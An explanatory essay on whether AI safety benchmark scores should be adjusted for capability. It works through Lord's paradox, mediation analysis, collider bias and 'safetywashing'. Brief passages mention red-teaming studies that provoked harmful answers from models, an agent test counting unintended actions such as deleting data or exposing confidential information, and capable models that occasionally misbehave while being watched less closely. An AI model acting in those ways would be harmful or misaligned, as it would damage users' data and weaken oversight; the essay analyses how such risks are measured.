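In an AI safety version of Lord's paradox, two labs each update all their models and test them before and after. Lab A's models average 80 on the safety test both times, and Lab B's average 60. Within each lab, the slope of the later score on the earlier one is 0.5, so a model that started 10 points above its lab's average ends about 5 points above it. Models with high scores for their lab tend to fall and those with low scores tend to rise, so individual scores can change while the averages stay the same.

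An analyst who compares gains finds none in either lab. An analyst who adjusts for the starting score works from this table:

| Score before the update | Expected score after, Lab A | Expected score after, Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 70 | 75 | 65 |
| 80 | 80 | 70 |

Lab A is 10 points ahead in every row. Both analysts calculated correctly, but the second analysis is more favorable to Lab A.

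Pearl's answer is that the two analyses estimate different effects. In Lord's story, sex affects a student's weight in September, which affects the weight in June, and sex also affects the June weight in other ways. The starting weight is a mediator. The same diagram fits the labs:

lab → starting score → final score

lab → final score

Let $a$ be the effect of the lab on the starting score, $c$ the effect of the starting score on the final score, and $b$ the direct effect of the lab on the final score. These letters do the same jobs as in the running example, with the starting score in the place of capability. Choosing Lab A over Lab B changes the final score by $b + ac$. The gain is the final score minus the starting score, and the lab changes the starting score by $a$, so the total effect on the gain is

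$$TE = (b + ac) - a = b - a(1 - c)$$

and the direct effect, with the starting score held fixed, is

$$DE = b$$

Here $a = 20$, $b = 10$ and $c = 0.5$. The total effect on the gain is 10 − 20 × 0.5, or zero, and the direct effect is 10. A customer choosing between the labs would want the effect on the final score, which is 20.

Pearl also explains why the two findings seem contradictory. People expect a group that does better at every starting level to do better overall. This expectation, a form of the sure-thing principle in decision theory, holds for causal effects as long as the subgroups keep the same sizes. But Lab A has more models with high starting scores, and a model gains half a point less for every point higher it starts. Lab A's models start 20 points higher on average, which reduces their average gain by 10 points and exactly offsets their 10-point advantage at each starting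 level.

In the running example, adjustment made a real gain look smaller. Here it makes Lab A's update appear to have an advantage, even though Lab A's models are no safer on average than before. A company that reported the 10 points as an improvement would mislead its users.

### When only the adjusted analysis is right

Pearl then considers Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown's version of the story, in which students eat in one of two dining rooms that serve different diets. Heavier students tend to choose one of the rooms. Starting weight now influences the treatment, so it is a confounder.

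For an AI version, imagine one company with two update procedures. Its engineers mostly use procedure A on models that already score well and procedure B on the rest:

starting score → choice of procedure → final score

starting score → final score

The scores can be the same as before, with averages of 80 and 60 and a slope of 0.5, but this time the analyst who compares gains is wrong. A model that starts at 80 stays at 80 under procedure A but would have fallen to 70 under procedure B. Procedure A is therefore 10 points better, which only the adjusted analysis shows. In the dining-room version, Pearl calls the statistician who ignores starting weight "flatly wrong", provided that nothing unmeasured affects both the choice of room and the final weight.

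No statistical test on the scores could distinguish the two cases. As with capability, the analyst has to know whether the lab produced the starting scores or the starting scores determined the treatment.

Holland and Rubin (1983), in *On Lord's Paradox*, had reached a less definite conclusion. They accept both statisticians' descriptions of the data. But the effect of a diet is the difference between what happened and what would have happened on another diet, and everyone in Lord's story ate the same food. Each statistician's causal conclusion therefore depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data.

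In the lab example, one assumption is that every model would have kept its old score without the update, in which case neither update had any effect. Another is that the testers replaced their old attacks with new ones between the two tests, so that without an update each model would have scored 30 plus half its earlier score. Lab A's average would then have dropped to 70 and Lab B's would have stayed at 60, so Lab A's update added 10 points and Lab B's added nothing. Both labs updated all their models, so nobody can check which assumption is right.

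Pearl objects that Holland and Rubin leave open Lord's general question of when an analyst should allow for earlier differences. An analyst can answer it with a causal diagram, even without assuming a straight-line relationship. But the diagram is itself an untestable assumption, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They differ more on what can count as a cause. Pearl says Holland and Rubin did not treat sex as a cause because they held that only something people can manipulate has an effect. "Lab" falls somewhere between sex and something people can manipulate. A customer can switch from Lab B to Lab A, but it is not clear what it would mean for one of Lab B's existing models to have come from Lab A.

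### Two labs are only two units

In *Rothamsted Statistics meets Lord's Paradox*, the statistician Stephen Senn raises a different objection to the dining-room version. He agrees that the statistician who compares gains is wrong, but considers the one who adjusts "not unambiguously right". Senn imagines two halls with 100 students each, where everyone in a hall gets the same diet. Because the university assigns diets to halls rather than to individual students, the experiment has only two units, regardless of how many students are weighed.

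This affects the estimate as well as its precision. The adjustment uses the slope among students in the same hall to correct for a difference between halls, but the slope between halls may be different. With two labs, the analyst would need to know how much of the 20-point gap between their averages would have lasted if their updates had been equally good. If half of it would have lasted, in line with the slope within each lab, Lab A's update was 10 points better. If all of it would have lasted, perhaps because Lab A has a permanently better safety team, the updates were equally good. The analyst can't tell which is true from data on only two labs.

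Senn illustrated the danger in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing* by simulating 20 pairs of halls in which one diet always made students 5 kg lighter than the other. When the halls also differed at random in ways unrelated to diet, the adjusted analysis favoured the better diet in some pairs and the worse one in others, often with great apparent precision. Every pair led to the same conclusion once Senn removed these random differences.

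Replying to Senn's first post, Pearl pointed out that every causal conclusion from observational data needs untestable assumptions, and that the useful question is what follows once an analyst has stated them. Pearl also noted that the paradox appears in the average gains, before anyone calculates a standard error. Both points are fair, but Senn's warning about the two slopes also concerns the average gains, and the warning about precision matters in practice for AI, where a handful of developers make most of the important models. Sander Greenland, commenting on the simulation, observed that even randomly assigning the diets to two halls would achieve almost nothing, since it would only randomise the direction of the confounding.

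The 100 pairs in XL-SafetyBench come from ten models and ten languages, so they contain much less information than 100 independent results would. Wang and colleagues accounted for this kind of grouping in their audit by resampling whole developers.

The way treatments reach the models determines what an analyst can learn. Senn (2022), in *Lauding Lord*, sets out four designs for the diet study, each of which needs its own analysis. Their equivalents for two labs and two updates would be:

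| How the updates are assigned | What the data can show |
|---|---|
| Each lab gets one update at random | Nothing reliable about the updates, because lab and update always go together |
| Base models go to a lab at random, and each lab has its own update | The combined effect of lab and update |
| Each lab gives each update to a random half of its models | The effect of the update, with differences between labs removed |
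| Every model gets an update at random, whichever lab it belongs to | The effect of the update, if differences between labs are small |

Real comparisons between developers mostly resemble the top row, without the random assignment. Adjusting for each model's starting score or capability doesn't turn them into one of the designs in the lower rows.

### Aptitude, IQ and capability

An example that Lord published in 1969, which Pearl also quotes, is closer to the case of safety and capability scores than the weight example is, because it involves two different measures instead of one quantity measured in June and September. A group of underprivileged students gets lower average grades in the first year of college than a comparison group, and also arrived with lower average scores on an aptitude test. Lord asks whether the difference in aptitude accounts for the difference in grades, or whether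 the groups would achieve differently even after allowing for aptitude.

No one can subtract an aptitude score from a grade, so the analyst has no gain to compute and has to choose between adjusting and not adjusting. The diagram is the familiar one, with disadvantage in the place of the training method:

disadvantage → aptitude score → grades

disadvantage → grades

If the adjustment removes most of the gap in grades, that would show that disadvantage lowers grades mainly through whatever the aptitude test measures. The students would still have lower grades, just as users still get the 3 safety points that come through capability.

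The example also shows that whether a variable is "preexisting" depends on the treatment being studied. Students take the aptitude test before college, so it is a pre-treatment measurement in a study of college teaching. In a study of disadvantage it is a mediator, because students take it after about eighteen years of advantage or disadvantage.

Lord did see a reason to adjust for a difference of this kind. A farmer may find that a treatment changes both a crop's yield and the height of its plants. If the farmer can control height in some other way, it makes sense to ask how the treatment affects yield at a fixed height. The direct effect of a safety method is similarly useful to someone who can hold capability fixed, such as a company choosing between two methods for a model whose capability it will not allow to change.

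Psychologists have argued for years about adjusting for IQ, which resembles a capability score even more closely. Like the score from *Safetywashing*, IQ combines results from many mental tests into one number for general ability. Researchers who compare children with and without a developmental disorder often adjust for IQ to make sure that a poor result on a memory or attention test isn't just a sign of low general ability.

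In *Why IQ is not a covariate in cognitive studies of neurodevelopmental disorders*, Dennis, Francis and colleagues (2009) argue that researchers shouldn't adjust for IQ when comparing children with these disorders to other children. Unlike an adult who has a stroke, a child with a developmental disorder had no earlier period of normal development, so any IQ score comes after the disorder began and "can never be separated from the effects of the condition". Adjusting for IQ compares the two groups as if the disorder had not affected general ability.

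*Quantifying the resolution of spatial and temporal representation in children with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome* reports analyses with and without IQ for children who are missing a small piece of chromosome 22. When IQ was included in the regression, none of the predictors remained significant for the tests of how finely the children perceive time. The researchers regard low IQ as part of what defines the group and consider it largely unsuitable as a control.

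Adjustment can create differences as well as remove them. In *Impairments in error processing and their association with ADHD symptoms in individuals born preterm*, after adjustment for IQ, group differences in the speed and steadiness of reactions were no longer significant, while a difference in memory for digits between people born preterm and people with ADHD became significant. Most of the other results did not change. The researchers suggest that the differences that lost significance may reflect impairments related to IQ. If so, and if preterm birth lowered those people's IQ, their slower reactions are still a consequence of preterm birth.

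*Cognitive and Behavioral Disorders in Children with Neurofibromatosis Type 1*, a review of research on a genetic disorder, describes adjusting for IQ as still controversial and finds no recommendations about when to do it. A researcher can reasonably ask whether the disorder weakens attention beyond what low general ability would produce, which is a question about a direct effect. Readers misinterpret the answer when they treat it as a measure of how much the disorder harms children overall.

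A safety method that a developer applies to a finished base model is like the stroke, because the model developed normally first. Filtering the pretraining data is like the developmental disorder, because all of the model's capability scores come after the filtering.

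## Why the adjusted score may not be the direct effect either

Analysts who adjust for capability lose the indirect effect, but they may reasonably want only the direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill prevents some clots by preventing pregnancies. Its total effect therefore depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant, while its direct effect is biological and carries over from one population to another. The 2 points that the invented training method adds directly might likewise be more stable than the full 5.

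But a regression gives those 2 points only under strict conditions. When the conditions fail, the adjusted score is neither the total effect nor the direct effect, and it can have the wrong sign.

### Setting capability and selecting for it

Statisticians define a direct effect by what would happen if someone could set a model's capability. A regression only compares models that happen to be equally capable, so the adjusted score may not be the direct effect.

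Let $S(t,k)$ be the safety score a model would have if someone set its treatment to $t$ and its capability to $k$, and let $C(t)$ be the capability it would have if someone set only its treatment. Pearl distinguishes three effects, each averaged over all the models:

$$\text{controlled direct effect at } k = S(1,k) - S(0,k)$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = S(1,C(0)) - S(0,C(0))$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = S(0,C(1)) - S(0,C(0))$$

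The controlled direct effect is the difference the method would make to the score if every model had the same capability $k$. The natural direct effect is the difference the method would make if each model kept the capability it would have had without the method. The natural indirect effect is how much the score would change if each model had the capability the method would have given it, but didn't get the method itself. In the running example, both direct effects are 2 points and the indirect effect is 3.

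The natural and controlled direct effects can differ when the treatment's effect depends on the mediator. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient would take no aspirin without it. It has a controlled direct effect if a doctor makes sure the patient takes aspirin with or without the drug. For AI models, the controlled effect would matter to a regulator that held all models to one level of capability, and the natural effect would matter to a developer who wanted to use a safety method but stop it from changing capability.

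Natural effects are hard to estimate because $S(1,C(0))$ combines having the method with the capability the same model would have had without it. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that even a trial that gives every subject both the treatment and the alternative, in random order, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014), researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years, until the 2001 paper set out assumptions that make them estimable. Naimi et al. (2014) argue that natural effects are hard to interpret because they rely on such "cross-world" combinations.

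AI developers are better placed than doctors because they can train two copies of one base model, one with the method and one without, and measure the capability of both. They would still need a way to lower the treated copy's capability to the untreated copy's level without changing anything else.

### Assumptions about common causes

*Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, lists four assumptions for natural effects. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* requires only two of them for the controlled direct effect. As *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* points out, assigning the treatment at random guarantees two of the four. In terms of safety scores, they are:

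| Assumption | How it could fail | Needed for | Guaranteed by a coin toss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured common cause of method and safety | Cautious developers adopt the method and also do other safety work | Controlled and natural effects | Yes |
| No unmeasured common cause of capability and safety | A skilled team improves both | Controlled and natural effects | No |
| No unmeasured common cause of method and capability | Developers try the method on their strongest models first | Natural effects | Yes |
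| No common cause of capability and safety that the method changes | The method makes the model reason for longer | Natural effects | No |

The last assumption rules out measured causes as well as unmeasured ones. Suppose a safety method makes a model reason for longer. That can make the model more capable but also slower, and slowness caused collisions when agents had to steer through a moving environment. If the analyst ignores reasoning length, it remains a common cause of capability and safety. If the analyst holds it fixed, the comparison leaves out any harm the method does by slowing the model down, which is part of the method's direct effect.

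The controlled direct effect doesn't need this assumption, but an ordinary regression can still give a biased estimate of it. Robins and Greenland recommend G-computation, which models each step of the causal chain and then calculates the outcome under each intervention. They found that conventional adjustment can be biased even in a trial that randomises both the exposure and a way of blocking the intermediate variable.

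Researchers have often overlooked common causes of the mediator and the outcome. Pearl notes that Charles Judd and David Kenny recognised the problem in 1981, but that Reuben Baron and Kenny left it out of their influential 1986 article on mediation. Most social scientists and psychologists then ignored it. An analyst who adds a capability score to a regression and reads off a direct effect also ignores these common causes.

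### An unmeasured cause of both scores

So far, we have assumed that whatever made some untreated models unusually capable affected safety only through capability. But better data or a more skilled post-training team could easily make a model safer in other ways too.

Call this unmeasured cause $U$. Suppose each unit of $U$ adds one unit of capability and also adds $d = 6$ safety points by a separate route. (The letter $d$ had another meaning in the first regression equation.) Suppose too that $U$ accounts for half of the variance in capability within each group, and unrelated factors $v$ for the other half:

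$$C = aT + U + v$$

$$S = bT + cC + dU + e$$

A coin toss still decides which models get the method, so the two groups have the same average $U$. The difference between their average safety scores is therefore still the total effect, $b + ac$, or 5 points.

To see what the regression returns, take a model that is one unit more capable than the average for its group. Since $U$ supplies half the variation, such a model has half a unit more $U$ than average. The group's average capability is $aT$, so the expected value of $U$ is $(C - aT)/2$. Putting this into the safety equation gives

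$$\operatorname{E}[S \mid T, C] = bT + cC + \frac{d}{2}(C - aT) = \left(b - \frac{ad}{2}\right)T + \left(c + \frac{d}{2}\right)C$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $c = 3$ and $d = 6$, the coefficient on the method is 2 − 3, or −1. The direct effect is +2 and the total effect is +5, yet the analyst would report that the method makes models less safe. The average safety scores are now:

| | Capability 0 | Capability 1 |
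|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 0 | 6 |
| With the method | −1 | 5 |

The average treated model (bottom right) scores 5 points higher than the average untreated model (top left), but within each column the treated models score 1 point lower. At capability 1, the treated models have average data and teams, and their extra capability comes from the method. The untreated models reached the same capability partly by having half a unit more $U$. This adds 3 points to their safety score, while the method directly adds only 2 points to the treated models' score.

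Residual scores have nearly the same problem. The treated models' average residual is 0.8 points below that of the untreated models.

### The birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists found this kind of reversal in real data. Smokers' babies die more often overall, but when Jacob Yerushalmy compared only babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked were *less* likely to die. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* reports that the pattern flips at about 3,000 grams, above which smokers' babies are more likely to die. Later studies found similar crossovers between twins and single babies, older and younger mothers, and women with and without high blood pressure in pregnancy.

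The usual explanation is that birth weight is a collider:

smoking → low birth weight ← birth defect → death

*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an account by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. If a small baby's mother smokes, smoking probably explains the low weight. If she doesn't, the baby must be small for some other reason, perhaps malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be much more dangerous than smoking. Comparing only small babies therefore means comparing the smokers' babies with an unusually ill group.

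Capability has the same place in the AI example:

method → capability ← good data → safety

Comparing models with equal capability links the method to poor data, even though the coin toss made them unrelated. Pearl explains that including a mediator in a regression "does not physically disable the paths going through" it, and only matches cases with equal values of the mediator. If someone could instead set every model's capability to 1, treated and untreated models would still have equally good data on average, and the treated ones would be 2 points safer.

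The explanation for the birth data isn't settled. One rival approach counts every fetus still in the womb at a given week as at risk, while the standard approach counts only the babies born that week. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes a version of the puzzle in which preeclampsia's direct effect appears to lower the baby's risk of death, while its effect through preterm birth raises it. Few doctors would conclude that preeclampsia protects babies, and an analyst who finds that a sensible safety method has a negative effect at equal capability should be just as suspicious.

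The reversal in the AI example follows from the equations, whatever explains the birth data. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues write in *Collider stratification bias II* (2024) that estimates with this bias don't reflect a causal relationship in any population, including the one the data came from. So the −1 isn't the method's effect on weak models, strong models or any other group.

### How large the bias could be

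If $U$ accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in capability within each group, the regression returns $b - asd$. With $d = 6$, the estimate reaches zero when $s$ is a third.

Shares of that size are plausible. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) breaks down the variation in models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU, by source. Training compute explains 32% of the variation, and advances that all developers share explain 3% to 10%. Developer-specific factors, which the paper attributes to proprietary technology, explain 14% to 34%. If these developer-specific factors were $U$, the estimated effect would be between about 1.2 points and zero, even though the direct effect is 2 points.

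No one has measured $d$, though, and 6 is a large value. If $s$ is a quarter and $d = 1$, the estimate would be 1.75, which is close enough for most purposes. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Training on more technical material might make a model more capable and also teach it more about weapons. In that case $d$ is negative on a test of hazardous knowledge, and the adjusted score makes the method look better than it is.

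Where there are enough models, comparing treated and untreated ones from the same developer removes part of this bias. Differences between that developer's projects, such as a new data set or a change of staff, can still bias the comparison.

Comparing the two common ways to calculate an indirect effect doesn't reveal the error. One subtracts the regression's estimate of the direct effect from the total effect, which here gives 5 − (−1) = 6 points. The other multiplies the method's effect on capability by the regression's coefficient on capability, which gives 1 × 6 = 6 points. The true indirect effect is 3 points. Pearl notes that the two calculations always agree in a linear regression, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

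The adjusted score can also match the direct effect by accident, because noise in the capability score raises the estimate, as it did without $U$. If only half the variance in the score reflects real capability (a reliability of 0.5), the regression subtracts half of 6 from the total effect of 5 and returns 2, which is the direct effect. If the analyst then improved the benchmarks until the reliability reached 0.8, the estimate would fall to 0.2.

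Researchers can avoid the problem by changing capability experimentally instead of just observing it. In Pearl's example, a study programme raises exam results partly by getting students to do more homework. Researchers could offer an incentive to do homework to randomly chosen students, which would show how much homework matters without relying on which students choose to do it. For AI models, a randomly assigned limit on reasoning could play the same role. If such an experiment showed that one unit of capability adds 3 safety points, subtracting 3 from the total effect would leave the correct direct effect of 2. This works only if the limit affects safety through capability alone, and the collisions caused by slow reasoning suggest it may not.

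### When the method changes what capability does

These calculations all assume that one unit of capability adds the same number of safety points with or without the safety method. Some methods probably work by changing how much capability adds to safety. For example, knowing more chemistry won't necessarily make a model refuse to help a poisoner, but once training has taught it to refuse, that knowledge helps it recognise a disguised request for a poison.

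In this new invented example, safety doesn't rise with capability at all without the method:

| Capability | Safety without the method | Safety with the method | Gain from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Suppose the analyst has four models, one at each level, and all four had the method. The fitted line, $40 + 10C$, passes through every point, so every residual is zero. Residualization attributes all the differences in safety to capability and none to the method, although without the method all four models would score 40. Adding the method to the regression as a variable doesn't help, because every model has the same value for it.

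A more realistic sample might contain two older models without the method, with capability scores of 1 and 2, and two newer ones with it, with capability scores of 3 and 4. Their safety scores are 40, 40, 70 and 80, so the newer pair scores 35 points higher on average. The fitted line now has a slope of 15, which is steeper than the true relationship in either group. The newer pair's average residual is only 5 points higher than the older pair's, even though the whole 35-point gain would disappear without the method.

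Interaction also makes it unclear what "the indirect effect" is. Suppose the method raises a model's capability from 2 to 3 and its safety score from 40 to 70, a total effect of 30 points. The natural direct effect is 20, because a treated model with capability 2 would score 60. The natural indirect effect is zero, because an untreated model with capability 3 would still score 40. The remaining 10 points arise only when the method and the extra capability are both present.

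Researchers disagree about where to count those 10 points. Pearl's definition leaves them out of the indirect effect. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* defines the indirect effect as the result of changing the mediator while the treatment is in place, which would make that effect 10 points. Anyone who reports how much of a safety gain "came through capability" would have to say which definition they used.

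Pearl works through a case of this kind with invented data on the study programme:

| | Pass rate with more than 3 hours of homework a week | Pass rate with less | Students who do more than 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Without the programme | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The programme raises the overall pass rate by 46 percentage points. If it stopped encouraging homework, it would still raise the rate by 32 points, so 14 points depend on the extra homework. But the same extra homework without the programme would raise the rate by only 3.5 points. Homework therefore accounts for 30% of the programme's effect by the first calculation and about 8% by the second. Robins and Greenland had already shown that when an exposure and an intermediate variable interact, even a trial that randomises both can't separate the direct effect from the indirect one. Such a trial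 can still show how much of the exposure's harm would go away if the intermediate variable were controlled.

Real models have shown an interaction like the one in the safety example. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people try to provoke harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They tested four types of model: a plain language model; one with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that used rejection sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the ones that score best; and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's answers. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three types showed a flat trend.

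*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports a similar result for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks. Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably more robust, but adversarial training worked better on larger models. Both studies are good evidence that training can change the link between capability and safety. But they used models much weaker than today's and measured size instead of a capability score, so we can't infer much from them about how strong the interaction is now.

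### Tying safety to scale

Ren and colleagues, whose correlations raised the question of capability adjustment, want developers to create interactions of this kind. The NeurIPS version of *Safetywashing* proposes judging a new safety method both by its effect on safety scores and by "how much these methods make desired safety properties more correlated with scale". As a successful example, they credit RLHF with linking lower toxicity to larger models, something pretraining and instruction tuning had struggled to do. If a method makes models safer as they become more capable, safety will keep improving without a new fix for each generation.

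If every developer used a method that fully met this aim, nothing would be left in the residual, as in the sample of four treated models. An analyst looking for progress in residual scores would find none because the method had worked everywhere.

Ren and colleagues also recommend safety benchmarks with a low correlation, but that advice is for researchers choosing a problem to work on. Researchers designing a method should try to raise the correlation until further work is unnecessary. These two pieces of advice are consistent. The conflict arises when someone scores models using the low correlation recommended for benchmarks.

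But correlation is an imperfect measure of this kind of success. If the method in the example added 1 point per unit of capability instead of 10, the correlation would still be perfect, but the most capable model would gain only 4 points. A method could also raise the correlation by making weak models less safe without changing strong ones. The slope of the line and the unadjusted scores would reveal both problems.

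In a comment on the forum post by adamk and colleagues, nostalgebraist argued that a benchmark's openness to safetywashing depends on the slope, meaning how much its score rises with capability. adamk replied that the team hadn't thought closely about slopes and had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure for all the benchmarks, but agreed that a benchmark can have a high correlation and still be hard to misuse. This happens if its scores barely differ between models, because a targeted safety method would then usually stand out.

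### Analysing each class of models separately

The remedy that Ren and colleagues propose is to analyse each class of models on its own, such as base models, chat models or models with adversarial training. Comparing the classes then shows how a technique changes the link between capability and safety. Some of their correlations with capability, where higher scores always mean safer, are:

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
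|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks (CyberSecEval 2, MITRE) | −0.25 | +0.55 |
| Refusing biological and chemical requests (HarmBench) | −0.54 | −0.04 |
| Refusing cybercrime requests (HarmBench) | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Writing secure code when asked (CyberSecEval 2, Instruct) | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Written answers on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.73 | +0.55 |

The first row shows the kind of interaction a pooled analysis could hide. More capable base models were slightly more willing to help with cyberattacks, while more capable chat models were less willing. With 24 base and 22 chat models, the difference between the two correlations is nearly three standard errors, although the models aren't independent, since many chat models come from base models in the same sample. The interaction goes in the opposite direction for secure code, where the tendency for more capable models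 to do worse was stronger among chat models.

The last row shows why comparing correlations isn't enough. Ren and colleagues report that chat models generally gave more truthful answers than base models, even though their truthfulness was less correlated with capability (0.55, versus 0.73 for base models). The difference could easily be chance. If it is real, training improved the safety score while weakening the correlation, and someone who looked only at correlations would count that as a step backwards.

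Residual scores also miss the method's effect when each class gets its own line. In the invented example, the treated class's line still fits perfectly, so every residual in that class is still zero. The effect appears only in the gap between the treated and untreated lines, which is 10 points at capability 1 and 40 points at capability 4. The analyst has to compare the lines at the levels of capability that matter and report how the gap changes.

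That requires untreated models, which may not exist at the highest capability levels. If every leading developer uses a method, the analyst has to guess how a highly capable model would behave without it by extending a line from weaker models. Base models are an awkward substitute because they differ from chat models in every part of post-training, and a model that has never learned to follow instructions can fail to help a criminal without refusing. The chat models in the study also came from several developers who trained them differently, so the label "chat" doesn't identify a single treatment.

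The gap between the lines doesn't give the total effect either, because it still compares models of equal capability. If better data or more skilled teams make models both more capable and safer, the gap has the same bias as the regression that returned −1.

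## The case for adjusting for capability

People who favour adjusting for capability usually accept that greater capability can make models safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika set out much of the case in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), two years before they both worked on *Safetywashing*. They accept that more intelligent models "could more easily avoid failures and act more safely". For example, an agent that understands the world better should cause fewer unintended side effects, and one that plans further ahead may avoid steps it can't undo. But a more intelligent model can also do more damage, either on its own or for a malicious user, and intelligence doesn't make it honest or kind. They therefore consider capability's overall effect on safety mixed.

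Supporters draw four arguments from this, about credit, research priorities, marketing and risk.

### Gains that would have come anyway

Suppose a safety researcher starts with model A and produces either model B, which is safer and equally capable, or model C, which is safer and more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard B as a clear improvement. They are less sure about C because its extra capability could help or harm. They want safety research to improve safety "more than it would have been improved by default", which is the idea behind differential safety progress.

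The default matters because AI companies already spend heavily on capability. If next year's models will be more truthful whatever safety researchers do, a safety team that makes this year's model more truthful by making it smarter has only produced the gain sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, in which an image classifier identifies pictures unlike its training data. Among ordinary classifiers, those that label photographs more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. A method that improves both in the usual proportion leaves the classifier no safer than its accuracy would predict, but other methods improve anomaly detection by more than the usual proportion.

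This is a good argument about credit, because a funder choosing between safety teams should ask what would have happened without each of them. But credit is different from benefit. If a charity installs water pipes a year before the government would have, it deserves credit for only one year of clean water, even though the water is just as clean afterwards.

A line fitted through existing models may also be a poor estimate of the default, because those models' scores already include the effects of safety training.

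Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effects on safety and on general capability, and reporting both. They don't propose subtracting anything. For the invented training method, that means reporting a gain of 5 safety points and one unit of capability. Adjusting the safety gain to 2 treats the other 3 points as worth nothing, which is a stronger claim than saying the overall effect of extra capability is unclear.

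They also answer researchers who say that safety work must sometimes advance capability because some long-term problems appear only in stronger models. They reply that many neglected problems can be worked on without advancing capability, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build the stronger models. That is reasonable advice about which project to start, but it has little bearing on how to evaluate a model that already exists.

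### Problems that scaling leaves unsolved

Ren and colleagues are more concerned with where researchers should spend their time. They borrow from the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that as computing power grows, methods that make good use of it overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount. Similarly, a safety researcher could spend two years fixing a flaw that the next generation of models wouldn't have had anyway. Members of the team have also argued that choosing problems well would matter even more if AI systems took over much of AI research, because safety work might then get only a small share of the computing power.

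This argument depends on capability producing real improvements. Ren and colleagues want researchers to avoid working on a problem when scores on it correlate highly with capability, because they expect the problem to shrink as models become more capable.

The correlation alone doesn't show how quickly a safety problem will shrink. In HearsayBench, the test of advice for people in difficult circumstances, models that gave better advice overall also tended to give safer advice. Yet Iranmanesh and colleagues found that no model averaged more than 3.08 out of 5 for safety, while the best scores were 4.41 for understanding the situation and 4.76 for tone. GPT-6.1 Sol's advice was 1.06 points more feasible than Kimi K2.6's but barely safer. Such a problem could remain serious for several generations of models even if each one improves a little.

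A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the problem will persist or only that the test is noisy. Sehwag and colleagues conclude from the weak correlation in PropensityBench that developers must make safety an explicit goal, but they tested only twelve models, too few to establish this.

Moving researchers off these problems, as the advice suggests, might also slow the improvement, because the correlations come from a period when many people were working on them. This is probably a small worry for common misconceptions, because TruthfulQA scores had a 69.7% correlation with capability even among base models, but it is a larger worry for refusing dangerous requests. A researcher needs only a stable correlation to predict that a problem will shrink if everyone carries on as before, but must also believe that capability is causing the improvement to recommend that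 everyone stop working on it.

### Capability sold as safety

Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability research gets counted as safety research. People assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety work. Companies report safety scores that rise with capability because they want to look responsible, especially when the public or a regulator is watching. Researchers describe capability projects as safety projects to win grants.

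Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Half of its questions leave out the information needed to answer, so a model that names a person is probably relying on a stereotype. The other half supply the information, which makes them closer to a reading test. Scores on the second half had a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the first. BBQ's creators clearly presented the second half as a point of comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind have reported it as a safety result.

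Companies still advertise capability and safety together. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, calls the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" and mentions large improvements in understanding users' intentions. OpenAI also tells business customers that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal computer-use test covering mistakes such as deleting data or exposing confidential information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists several possible causes of Astra's better behaviour, including new robustness training and changes to the pretraining data, but does not estimate how much each contributed or how much came from general capability.

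Even if Astra is mostly just better at using computers, as a sceptic could fairly suspect, its customers still lose fewer files. The 89% figure would mislead them if the internal test didn't resemble their own work, but adjusting for capability can't reveal that. The figure would mislead a funder or regulator if OpenAI credited the whole gain to its safety researchers. That claim about the cause would be false, and the remedy is to correct it without changing the score.

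Adjusted scores also do little to stop developers who are determined to market their models as safe. Ren and colleagues argue that once a safety metric becomes popular, developers will be under strong pressure to drop any control for capability and raise the score by improving capability.

### Better behaviour and greater risk

The argument about risk is the strongest of the four. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model as its best-aligned release so far by a significant margin, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

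Anthropic gives several reasons why greater capability adds risk. A more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. It often works in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow. People also trust it with more powerful tools and watch it less closely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

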